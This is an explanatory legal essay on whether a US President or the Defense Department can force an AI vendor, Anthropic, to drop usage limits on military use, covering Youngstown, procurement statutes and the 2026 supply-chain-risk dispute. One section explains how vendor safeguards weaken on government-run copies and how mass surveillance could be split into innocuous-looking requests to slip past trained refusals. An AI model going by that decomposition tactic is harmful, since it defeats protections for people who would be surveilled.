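# Presidential authority over military AI and the government's power to make vendors give up usage limits

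## Background: powers over the military, federal contracts and AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They can analyse documents, write software and, with access to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a family of frontier models made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic supplies Claude under a usage policy that forbids certain applications. From late 2025 the US Department of Defense ("the Department", which has also called itself the Department of War since a September 2025 executive order) pressed its AI vendors to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and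 declared Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain.

The dispute is about who decides whether the military can use an AI model in a way that the law allows but the vendor's terms forbid. For example, a commander might want to put a model in a drone that picks its own targets and attacks them, against the vendor's terms. The Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not rule this out. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, without approving each target. The weapon would still have to pass an internal approval process and comply with the law of war.

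Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth replied that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but maintained that some uses are beyond what current models can do safely and reliably. Their disagreement was therefore about whether a seller interferes with military command by refusing to supply its product for one purpose. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Department had put any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the example is still hypothetical.

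### What the Constitution gives the President and Congress

The Constitution divides military power between the President and Congress. Article II makes the President commander in chief of the armed forces, with power to direct troops and operations. It separately requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". That duty covers much of what the government does away from the battlefield, including how it buys things, and it depends on laws that Congress has passed.

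The scope of the President's command power has long been disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *President's Constitutional Authority with Regard to the Armed Forces* (2025) collects the early authorities, several of which define the power narrowly. Alexander Hamilton described it in *The Federalist* as the "supreme command and direction" of the forces and nothing more. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850), the Supreme Court called it "purely military". The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 102* takes a broader view, in which the Commander in Chief Clause also bars Congress from interfering with the President's authority as commander and gives the President control of deployments in peacetime and of strategy and tactics in war. The Court came closer to that view in the *Prize Cases*, when it voted five to four to uphold President Lincoln's 1861 blockade of southern ports. It reasoned that the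 nation was under attack and the President had to act without waiting for Congress.

The Constitution lists more military powers for Congress than for the President. Article I lets Congress declare war, raise and support armies, provide a navy, and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress also controls spending, but may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. It enacted nearly all of Title 10 of the United States Code under its rule-making power, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Military Regulations*. Title 10 organises the Department and includes one of the two statutes that the Department later used against Anthropic.

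These powers extend to defence contracts. During the Second World War, Congress passed the Renegotiation Act, which let the government reopen contracts for war supplies. In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld the Act as a proper means of supporting armies. If Congress can revise the price in a signed war contract, it can very probably decide what a contract for an AI model must or must not permit.

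Congress's power over the military also has limits. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may pass all laws essential to fighting a war except those that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Constitutional Authority with Regard to the Armed Forces* (2025), the line between regulating the forces and directing campaigns "has proved elusive". A statute barring the purchase of a class of weapon looks like regulation, while one dictating which software a general must use on a given night looks like command. Rules on what an AI model may do in combat could count as either, depending on how Congress wrote them.

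Two early Supreme Court cases favour Congress over the President. In *Little v. Barreme*, Congress had authorised the navy to seize American merchant ships sailing to French ports, but the President's orders led a captain to seize one coming from a French port. The Court refused to give effect to the orders, although they might have been valid if Congress had passed no law on the matter. In *Brown v. United States*, a case from the War of 1812, the Court held that the President could not confiscate even enemy property without authority from Congress. Courts now usually sort presidential orders into three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the 1952 steel seizure case. The President's authority therefore depends heavily on what Congress has enacted, and Congress has enacted little on military AI. As of April 2026, it required reports on autonomous weapons but had passed no law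 on how the Department may use AI models or how reliable they must be.

A vendor has none of these powers, but it does have rights under ordinary property and contract law. It owns the model and may refuse to sell it, or set conditions on the sale, unless a valid law takes that choice away.

### Buyer power and sovereign power

The government can pressure a vendor as a buyer, by choosing what to purchase, from whom and on what terms. It can also act as a sovereign, with the power to punish the company and to issue commands it must obey whether or not it has agreed to them.

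The Department used its power as a buyer in the spring of 2026. By 1 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), it had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their models and services on its classified systems. It left out Anthropic, as a private company dissatisfied with a supplier's terms could have done. The classic authority is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), in which steel producers tried to challenge the minimum wages that government suppliers had to pay. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, reasoning that the government, like a private business, may decide with whom it will deal and on what terms. That freedom has since narrowed. Congress requires competition for most federal contracts, and the courts have held that officials may not use contracts to punish protected speech. But the government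 can still choose its suppliers, and Anthropic did not contest that in court.

The government can also use sovereign powers that do not depend on its being a customer. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and required the company to keep them from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Commerce was not buying anything, so Anthropic could not avoid the order by giving up a sale. The company switched off both models for all customers until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

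Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company put its annual revenue rate at $14 billion, so losing the whole agreement would have cost it less than 1 per cent of revenue a year. On 27 February Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic gave evidence in court, which the government did not rebut, that the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

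Many government actions have features of both. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, removed Anthropic from its catalogue of long-term, government-wide contracts. Dropping a supplier from a catalogue is normally a buyer's decision, but the GSA was carrying out the President's order to every agency. Whether the removal was a penalty is a question for retaliation law.

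### How a vendor can control what its model does

A usage limit's strength depends on how well the vendor can enforce it. Vendors have four main ways to do this, and most of them weaken when the model moves to government systems.

Developers set the earliest limits during training, when they adjust a model so that it tends to refuse some requests and handle others with care. These tendencies are part of the model itself, so every copy has them unless someone trains it further. They are also imprecise, because a model often has little information beyond the request it is given. Someone assembling files on a million people may send a million requests that each look like routine analysis, and a model trained to refuse "mass surveillance" may not detect that the requests are part of it.

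A vendor can also run filters, which are programs separate from the model that check requests and answers and can block them. On a commercial service, these protections can obstruct legitimate government users. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

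Contract terms bind the customer even when neither training nor filters can detect a prohibited use. But the vendor must learn of a breach before it can complain, sue or stop supplying the model, and a vendor that cannot see the prompts has to rely on the customer's honesty or a leak.

A vendor has the most control over its model when it runs the servers and customers reach the model over the internet. It can then close an account, change the model or shut it down, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the Department's systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

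Of the four controls, the model's training still works on a government-run copy, filters can remain but cannot block anything, the contract remains as a promise, and the vendor no longer controls the servers. The vendor keeps some influence over future versions, because a deployed model does not change by itself and the Department needs the vendor to train and agree to supply any improved version. The Department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, so the vendor cannot change a running system on its own.

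### Who writes the procurement rules, and who signs the contract

Federal purchasing follows several layers of rules. Congress passes the statutes, mainly Title 10 for defence purchases and Title 41 for public contracts generally. The Department, GSA and NASA jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for executive agencies, and the Department adds a defence supplement. Within those rules, the Secretary of Defense can issue policy instructions, and contracting officers, who have authority to bind the government, put the resulting clauses into individual contracts.

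The rules on supply chain risk show how statutes and departmental regulations work together. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system through something the government buys for it. The statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier on that ground, but only after consulting procurement officials and finding in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The defence supplement also requires a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. The Department wrote that requirement and could amend it, but must follow it until then.

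A prime contractor contracts directly with the government. A subcontractor contracts with the prime or another subcontractor and supplies part of what the prime has promised. Anthropic has been both. Its July 2025 agreement was directly with the Department, but Claude Gov reached the Department through partner companies' platforms, and those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

If the Department wants an any-lawful-use clause to cover a model supplied through a prime contractor, the prime must first obtain that right from the vendor. If the Department breaks a usage limit, a vendor that is only a subcontractor ordinarily has no contract with the government to sue under, and must take its complaint to the prime. An order excluding a company from subcontracts as well as prime contracts prevents it from supplying the Department either directly or through a prime.

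### Chronology, July 2025 to November 2026

In July 2025 the Department awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use clause, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered such language into all the Department's AI contracts. By mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Department was pressing four leading AI companies to accept these terms and considering a break with Anthropic. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. On the 27th President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C.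 § 4713. Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in separate cases in California and Washington. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the President's directive. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June. On 27 August the California court set aside the Section 3252 designation for good. On 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's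 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

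## The 1952 steel seizure and what a President can order alone

The Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel seizure case, is the leading authority on what a President can make a private company do without a statute. The case arose during the Korean War, after the steelworkers' union gave notice of a strike in December 1951. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that administered wage controls, and the union postponed the strike while the Board considered the dispute. In March 1952 the Board recommended terms, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then rescheduled the strike for 9 April.

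A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the companies could go on paying dividends. But Sawyer could now set the terms of employment, which the companies and the union had been disputing. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. He wrote again on 21 April that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

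Truman had other legal tools. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to halt a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him order goods for the armed forces from a producer and seize the plant if the producer failed to deliver. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets Presidents give defence orders priority over civilian ones, and at that time it also let them take property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either seizure law, and called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, it had considered letting Presidents seize plants in emergency strikes and voted the idea down.

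The companies sued Sawyer. A district court blocked the seizure on 30 April, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the companies on 2 June. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

### Why the majority ruled against Truman

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from ...". No statute authorised the seizure, and the government did not claim that one did. Black also rejected the constitutional arguments. Earlier cases had given commanders broad powers in a theatre of war, but keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The President's duty to execute the laws did not authorise the seizure either, because Truman was carrying out a policy he had made himself. Black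 accepted that Congress could have ordered the same seizure.

On this reasoning, Truman would have lost even if Congress had never passed a law about strikes. Most of the majority did not go that far. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted that a seizure needed specific authority. Justice Tom Clark thought the President had extensive powers in a grave emergency but had to follow whatever procedures Congress had laid down for it. Justice Harold Burton also relied on those procedures, and left open what a President might do if an invasion were imminent. The difference matters to AI vendors because Congress has legislated far less about AI models than it had about strikes.

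Later courts have mostly followed Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own. Jackson had been President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. He thought that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" according to what Congress has done, and sorted them into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers and all those that Congress can delegate. A challenger faces a heavy burden.
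2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which both branches may have authority. He expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory, and thought that inaction by Congress could in practice invite the President to act.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if Congress has no power over the subject.

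Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. No statute expressly barred the President from seizing a steel mill during a strike, but Jackson inferred Congress's opposition because it had provided other procedures, none of which Truman had used. The same inference would decide many disputes about AI vendors, since Congress has rarely forbidden specific actions but has often set procedures that officials must follow.

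### The case for the seizure

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, rejected the inference that Congress wanted to prohibit other seizures because it had allowed some, least of all when the defence programme depended on a seizure. Congress had voted $130 billion for defence and military aid since the Korean War began, and nobody could build the weapons without steel. Vinson argued that Truman was carrying out Congress's own programmes by keeping the mills open, and was preserving those programmes only until Congress could decide, much as a judge preserves the status quo before a trial.

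The companies did not dispute the government's evidence of an emergency. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett said under oath that 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military products. He added that American forces in Korea were holding the line "with ammunition and not with the lives of our troops".

Earlier seizures also supported Vinson's position. President Lincoln had seized the railway and telegraph lines into Washington without a statute. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* counts eight seizures of industrial plants during the First World War, and eleven during the Second, that had no definite basis in statute. In one of them, in June 1941, Roosevelt took over a California aircraft factory belonging to North American Aviation, and Jackson, then attorney general, defended the seizure.

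Jackson answered that a judge could not treat a government lawyer's public statements as legal authority, "even if the advocate was himself". He also distinguished the two seizures, partly because North American had binding contracts to supply the government. That distinction could matter to an AI vendor, which may also have such a contract. But if the contract contains the usage limits, enforcing it would not give the government the uses those limits exclude.

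The dissent is persuasive about the danger of delay. It is weaker on the Selective Service Act, which allowed seizure only after the government had placed an order and the producer had failed to fill it. If a President could skip those steps whenever they were inconvenient, Congress would have had little reason to write them. Vinson's argument also depended on the fact that the whole steel industry was about to stop, and he distinguished this from a case involving "even a single industrial plant". The loss of one AI vendor is a much smaller emergency when the military has others, as the Department did by May 2026.

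### Command of the forces and control over their suppliers

Truman's lawyers argued that because the President had sent troops to Korea under his own powers, he could also seize the means of supplying them. Jackson found this alarming because it would let a President increase his power over the domestic economy by sending forces abroad on his own authority.

The Constitution's text also counted against the argument. Congress raises the army and provides the navy, so supplying them is primarily its job. The Third Amendment lets the army house soldiers in private homes during a war only as the law prescribes. If a commander needs a law to use private homes, it is hard to see how he could seize a steel mill without one. Jackson was willing to give the President "the widest latitude" in directing the forces against foreign enemies. But he denied that there was "a military prerogative, without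 support of law, to seize persons or property" because the military needed them.

Most of this applies equally to a software company. An AI developer is a domestic business, and the military's reliance on its model does not bring its engineers or servers under military command. The law is less clear once the model runs on the military's own systems. Suppose a commander tells intelligence analysts to use an installed model for a task that the vendor's contract forbids. This is an order to subordinates about equipment they already have, which is close to the core of military command. The order may still breach the contract, and the vendor could demand compensation or refuse to supply the next version. But the government has not seized anything, so *Youngstown* would give the vendor little help.

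President Trump described the 2026 dispute in similar terms when he accused Anthropic of trying to force the Department to "obey their Terms of Service", in an announcement reported in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. That complaint has some force when the military already has the model, but much less when the vendor has not yet agreed to supply it.

A contract demand also differs from a seizure because the vendor can refuse it. Truman took the mills whether or not their owners agreed. A vendor that rejects the Department's request for an any-lawful-use clause loses the sale but keeps its property. *Youngstown* becomes relevant when the government responds to a refusal by doing more than buying from another vendor, such as ordering the company to hand over the model.

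### Later cases

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) gave Presidents more freedom to act. After Iran took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, sued for about $3.4 million it said it was owed for work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant, and obtained court orders holding Iranian property as security. To free the hostages, the United States agreed to release the assets and send such claims to an international tribunal. Carter cancelled the firm's hold on the property, and President Reagan then suspended its lawsuit.

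The Supreme Court upheld both steps. It held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 authorized the President to cancel the hold. No statute expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuit, but Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, and Congress had accepted the practice and passed laws to support it. Justice William Rehnquist, a former law clerk to Jackson, wrote the opinion and treated Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum. The decision shows that a President can sometimes override private contract claims without an explicit statute. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) it refused to extend the reasoning to an order from President George W. Bush that would have bound state courts.

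In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that the same emergency powers act does not let the President impose tariffs. The dissent argued for reading the President's statutory powers generously in foreign affairs. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chief Justice John Roberts's plurality relied instead on Congress's explicit and exclusive power over tariffs. The Constitution also explicitly gives Congress the power to supply the armed forces. But the President commands those forces, and Article II gives him no comparable role in setting tariffs, so the case only partly supports a defence vendor's position.

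*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) made presidential orders harder to challenge. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had not followed the base-closure law before President George H. W. Bush approved it. The Court ruled against them, holding that a President who exceeds the limits of a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the President's discretion. The Court said *Youngstown* was different because it involved "the conceded absence of any statutory authority".

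Government lawyers therefore have a strong reason to cite a statute, even a weak one. Citing one can turn a constitutional challenge into a dispute over what the statute permits, which a court may decline to hear. Truman's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, but modern lawyers would contest that point.

Despite *Dalton*, vendors can still sue the officials who carry out an order, as the steel companies sued Sawyer, and can argue that the order conflicts with another law. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order by President Clinton that barred federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had relied on a broad procurement law, but the court held that his order conflicted with federal labour law. The court read *Dalton* as covering only decisions that a statute leaves to the President without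 limits.

A more recent threat to *Youngstown* comes from *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former Presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution. The Court held that Congress cannot regulate, and courts cannot examine, acts within the President's "conclusive and preclusive" powers. It took that phrase from Jackson, who had used it to warn that courts should examine such claims with caution. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) describes a reading of the decision that would put almost any presidential order about executing the laws beyond review, probably including an order telling agencies to stop using a vendor. The essay rejects that reading because the Court repeatedly cited *Youngstown* with approval and could hardly have meant to overrule it without saying so. This is convincing as an account of current law, but the Court could still adopt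 the broader reading later.

### Three imagined orders to an AI vendor

A President with a suitable statute can do a great deal to an AI company. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government had no coherent standard for using this power. But Congress had passed export control laws, so the order at least began in Jackson's first category. The three orders imagined here have no such clear support.

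Suppose a President orders every federal agency to stop buying one company's AI models. The order is addressed to the President's own subordinates and takes no property, and a 1949 law lets the President set policies for federal purchasing. The order is very likely lawful if it covers only military systems and the reason for it is that the vendor's terms do not suit the Department.

The more an order looks like a penalty, the weaker the President's position. Just Security says courts owe substantial deference to an operational judgment about which tools the military should use, but it considers a government-wide ban combined with pressure on other companies a legal sanction. Congress has also set out how agencies may exclude a supplier as a security risk. The Foundation for American Innovation noted in a court brief that 41 U.S.C. § 4713, one of the two statutes used against Anthropic, requires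 notice to the supplier, a chance to respond, written findings and notification of Congress. A President who imposed the same exclusion without those steps would be close to Truman's position, because he would be replacing Congress's procedure with his own. The government could answer that the procedure applies only to exclusions under that statute and that agencies may stop buying a product for many ordinary reasons.

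A brief by former national security officials, as described by the Society for the Rule of Law, went further and argued that the President has no unilateral power to punish a company. Anthropic claimed unsuccessfully that the 2026 ban was beyond the President's legal power (ultra vires). *Youngstown* doesn't fit such a claim well, because the steel companies lost control of their mills, not just a customer as a banned vendor does.

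A President could tell the Department to insist on an any-lawful-use clause in its next contract, and the vendor could accept or decline the contract. An order deleting a vendor's usage limits would instead declare that the limits in existing agreements no longer apply and that the vendor must keep supplying the model without them.

Congress could authorise such an order, as it did for wartime prices in the Renegotiation Act, but has passed nothing similar for AI usage limits. The government might try to use the Defense Production Act, but Lawfare notes that the Act's core powers of compulsion were designed for steel mills and tank factories. Without a statute, the best precedent for the order is *Dames & Moore*, in which the President also interfered with private contract claims. But the Court relied on a long practice of settling claims against foreign governments, and Presidents have no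 comparable practice of rewriting American software contracts for the government's benefit.

If a court decided that Congress had not addressed the issue, the order would fall into Jackson's twilight zone, and the President would need to show a serious emergency. If the court decided that existing laws cover how the government may change or compel defence contracts, the order would fall into his third category and almost certainly fail. The order would probably fail in either case unless the military had no substitute for the model.

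Such an order might also achieve little, because the model would still have the refusals that the vendor trained into it. To remove them, the government would have to retrain the model or make the vendor's engineers do so, and the power to void a contract term does not include the power to compel people to work.

**Taking a copy of the model** is the closest of the three options to the steel seizure. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. With a copy of them and the software to run them, the government could operate the model without the vendor's help or permission. The vendor would keep its own copy, so the government could argue that it had taken less than Truman did. But much of their value comes from the vendor's ability to keep others from having them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth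 Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes.

An offer to pay the vendor would not settle whether a seizure was lawful. Vinson argued that the steel companies would receive compensation, and the majority still ruled against the seizure. Black also doubted that owners could recover any money if officials took their property without legal authority. An AI vendor would need a court order quickly, because it would have no reliable way to check that the government had deleted every copy of its model.

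The statutes do not clearly help the President. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recounts that in 1953, the year after *Youngstown*, Congress let the part of the Defense Production Act that allowed the government to requisition property expire. A court could treat that decision as the *Youngstown* Court treated the amendment that Congress rejected in 1947, as a sign that Congress did not want Presidents to have the power. The seizure provision of the 1948 Selective Service Act is still in force, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and no court has decided whether it covers the weights of an AI model. A President who ignored its procedure would repeat Truman's mistake. The government's best reply would be that Congress was not thinking about AI in 1947 or 1953, so its silence leaves the President free to act in a grave enough emergency. Clark's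 opinion partly supports that reply.

Few writers have applied *Youngstown* to AI companies directly. Mark and Scher (2025) come close, arguing that the government would need explicit authority from Congress to classify AI research or restrict the release of model weights. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, considers a seizure of the company itself. Under the structure Anthropic has planned for its stock market listing, two special shares would carry effective control of the company but no claim on its profits. The government might therefore try to take only those two shares and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to be valued. Shareholders could object, as the steel companies did, that the President needed approval from Congress. Porcaro thinks courts might be sceptical of such a novel seizure. If it succeeded, the company's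 new controllers could order the usage limits deleted and the model copied, so the government would not need to do either itself.

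## The January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" in AI contracts

The Department's first step, much milder than a seizure, was to change the terms on which it buys AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders, military commanders and the heads of defence agencies a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of it is about speed. Hegseth launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for military decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" and another to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. The order on contract terms takes up half a sentence on the fifth page.

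### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the Department's buying, 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The deadline was 8 July 2026.

The January 2026 memorandum did not include the text of the clause, and the Department had not published any wording when LexBlog described the memorandum. The phrase "any lawful use" leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful and whether a vendor must also remove the refusals it trained into its model.

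The order applies broadly, with no exception for small purchases or office work, so a chatbot that answers payroll questions would come with the same clause as a tool for choosing targets. It is less clear whether Hegseth meant to include "other transactions", flexible agreements that the law does not treat as procurement contracts. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Department was one of these.

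He also did not distinguish new contracts from existing ones. Under the standard terms for commercial purchases, the government cannot change a signed contract without the vendor's written agreement, so for existing contracts the order was an instruction to renegotiate. The Department had a strong bargaining position because the same terms let the government end a contract whenever it chooses.

Hegseth's stated reason was that the Department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the same memorandum, he described military AI as a race and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In a speech three days later, quoted by LexBlog, he defined responsible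 AI partly as AI used "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

There is a good practical case for a uniform clause. Vendors' policies differ and change, and an officer planning an operation can't be expected to compare eight of them. The clause also leaves the limits to elected lawmakers rather than to unelected writers of usage policies. But the case is weakened by the Department's power to write many of the rules that determine what it may lawfully do. For example, a Secretary could rewrite Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons without asking Congress or any vendor. Since Congress has enacted little on military AI, "any lawful use" currently includes many uses that no legislature has considered.

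### The government's freedom as a buyer

The main precedent for the government's power to set its own contract terms is still *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). A 1936 law required the government's suppliers to pay at least the minimum wage prevailing in their locality. The Secretary of Labor, Frances Perkins, set a single rate for steelmakers across a very large region, and the companies argued that a region that large could not be a "locality". The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because nobody has a legal right to the government's business, so it did not decide whether they were right about the region.

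A vendor that dislikes an any-lawful-use clause has no right to a contract without one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, during Anthropic's talks with the Department, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

*Lukens* is weaker support for a Secretary than for Congress, however. The Court treated the 1936 law as Congress's instructions to its own purchasing officials, so the freedom to set terms belongs to the government as a whole, and a Secretary has it only as far as Congress's other instructions allow. Suppliers can also now enforce many of those instructions, because Congress has passed laws since 1940 that let bidders challenge a purchase whose terms break procurement law, usually before the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims.

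### The rule that agencies buy software on its usual licence

Congress's instructions on commercial products are the most promising ones for a vendor. Since 1994, Congress has required agencies to buy commercially available products and services as far as practicable. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed in one of Anthropic's cases, sets out the statutes. This preference applies to the Department under 10 U.S.C. § 3453. Under 41 U.S.C. § 3307, clauses that the government adds to commercial purchases should either carry out a law or an executive order, or be consistent with standard commercial practice.

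The any-lawful-use clause fits this scheme badly because a Secretary's memorandum is neither a law nor an executive order, and AI companies ordinarily sell their models with usage policies. The associations have an interest here, since their members want to keep selling on their own terms, but the statutes do favor their position.

Under the long-standing text of section 12.212 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies buy commercial software on the licence that the seller customarily gives the public, provided that the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Section 227.7202 of the defence supplement has nearly the same rule. It adds that the Department must negotiate for any rights it needs beyond the usual licence, and that the vendor need not give them up unless it agrees.

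Courts have enforced rules of this kind. In *CGI Federal v. United States* (2015), the agency that runs Medicare wanted to delay payment to the contractors it hired to find overpayments. A federal appeals court ruled for one contractor because the new payment terms were inconsistent with customary commercial practice and the agency had not obtained a waiver.

These rules bind the Department when it buys commercial software under an ordinary contract, but they leave it considerable discretion. It can declare that it needs a model for every lawful mission, and judges rarely question the military's account of its needs. That argument is much stronger for an intelligence platform than for the payroll chatbot. The statute on competition in defence contracts allows restrictive conditions only as far as the agency needs them or another law authorises them, so a company that lost the payroll work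 over a weapons clause would have a reasonable complaint.

The regulations are also easier to change than the statutes. According to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the Department has been rewriting the whole defence supplement through "class deviations", which replace published rules immediately, with public comment later. These deviations took effect on 1 February 2026. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* replaces Part 227, which contains the software rule, and lasts until the Department withdraws it or makes it permanent. Hegseth's memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. A vendor would therefore do better to rely on the statute, § 3453, than on the regulation, section 227.7202.

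Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and most of these statutes, so the commercial licence rules would have done little to help Anthropic defend its own agreement with the Department. The rules were more relevant to the partner companies that supplied Claude Gov under ordinary contracts.

### Public comment on a new clause

Another statute, 41 U.S.C. § 1707, requires agencies, including the Department, to publish certain new procurement policies for public comment and normally wait 60 days before applying them. The requirement covers policies that involve spending public money and have either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. A standard clause for all AI contracts almost certainly qualifies, because it would change what every AI vendor has to sell.

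The memorandum alone probably did not violate § 1707, since it was an instruction to officials. The duty to publish would arise when the Department began using a standard clause. The Department could try to avoid that duty by negotiating the term separately with each company, since a term in one contract is not a policy. But a court could reasonably call the term a policy if it appears in every contract because the Secretary ordered it.

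Officials can skip the comment period in urgent and compelling circumstances, but the policy is then temporary and they must still invite comments. The Biden administration used this exception in 2021 for its rule that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19. Its budget office first approved the rule without inviting comment, then replaced that approval with a new one, asked for comments and cited urgency. Hegseth's wartime language would support a similar claim, although the 180-day deadline makes the urgency harder to believe.

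Even a complete victory under § 1707 would only delay the clause. The Department could publish it, read the objections and adopt it anyway.

### Presidential orders and the "economy and efficiency" test

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets Presidents set purchasing policies, is meant to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. Courts have disagreed about how far the President's power under it goes.

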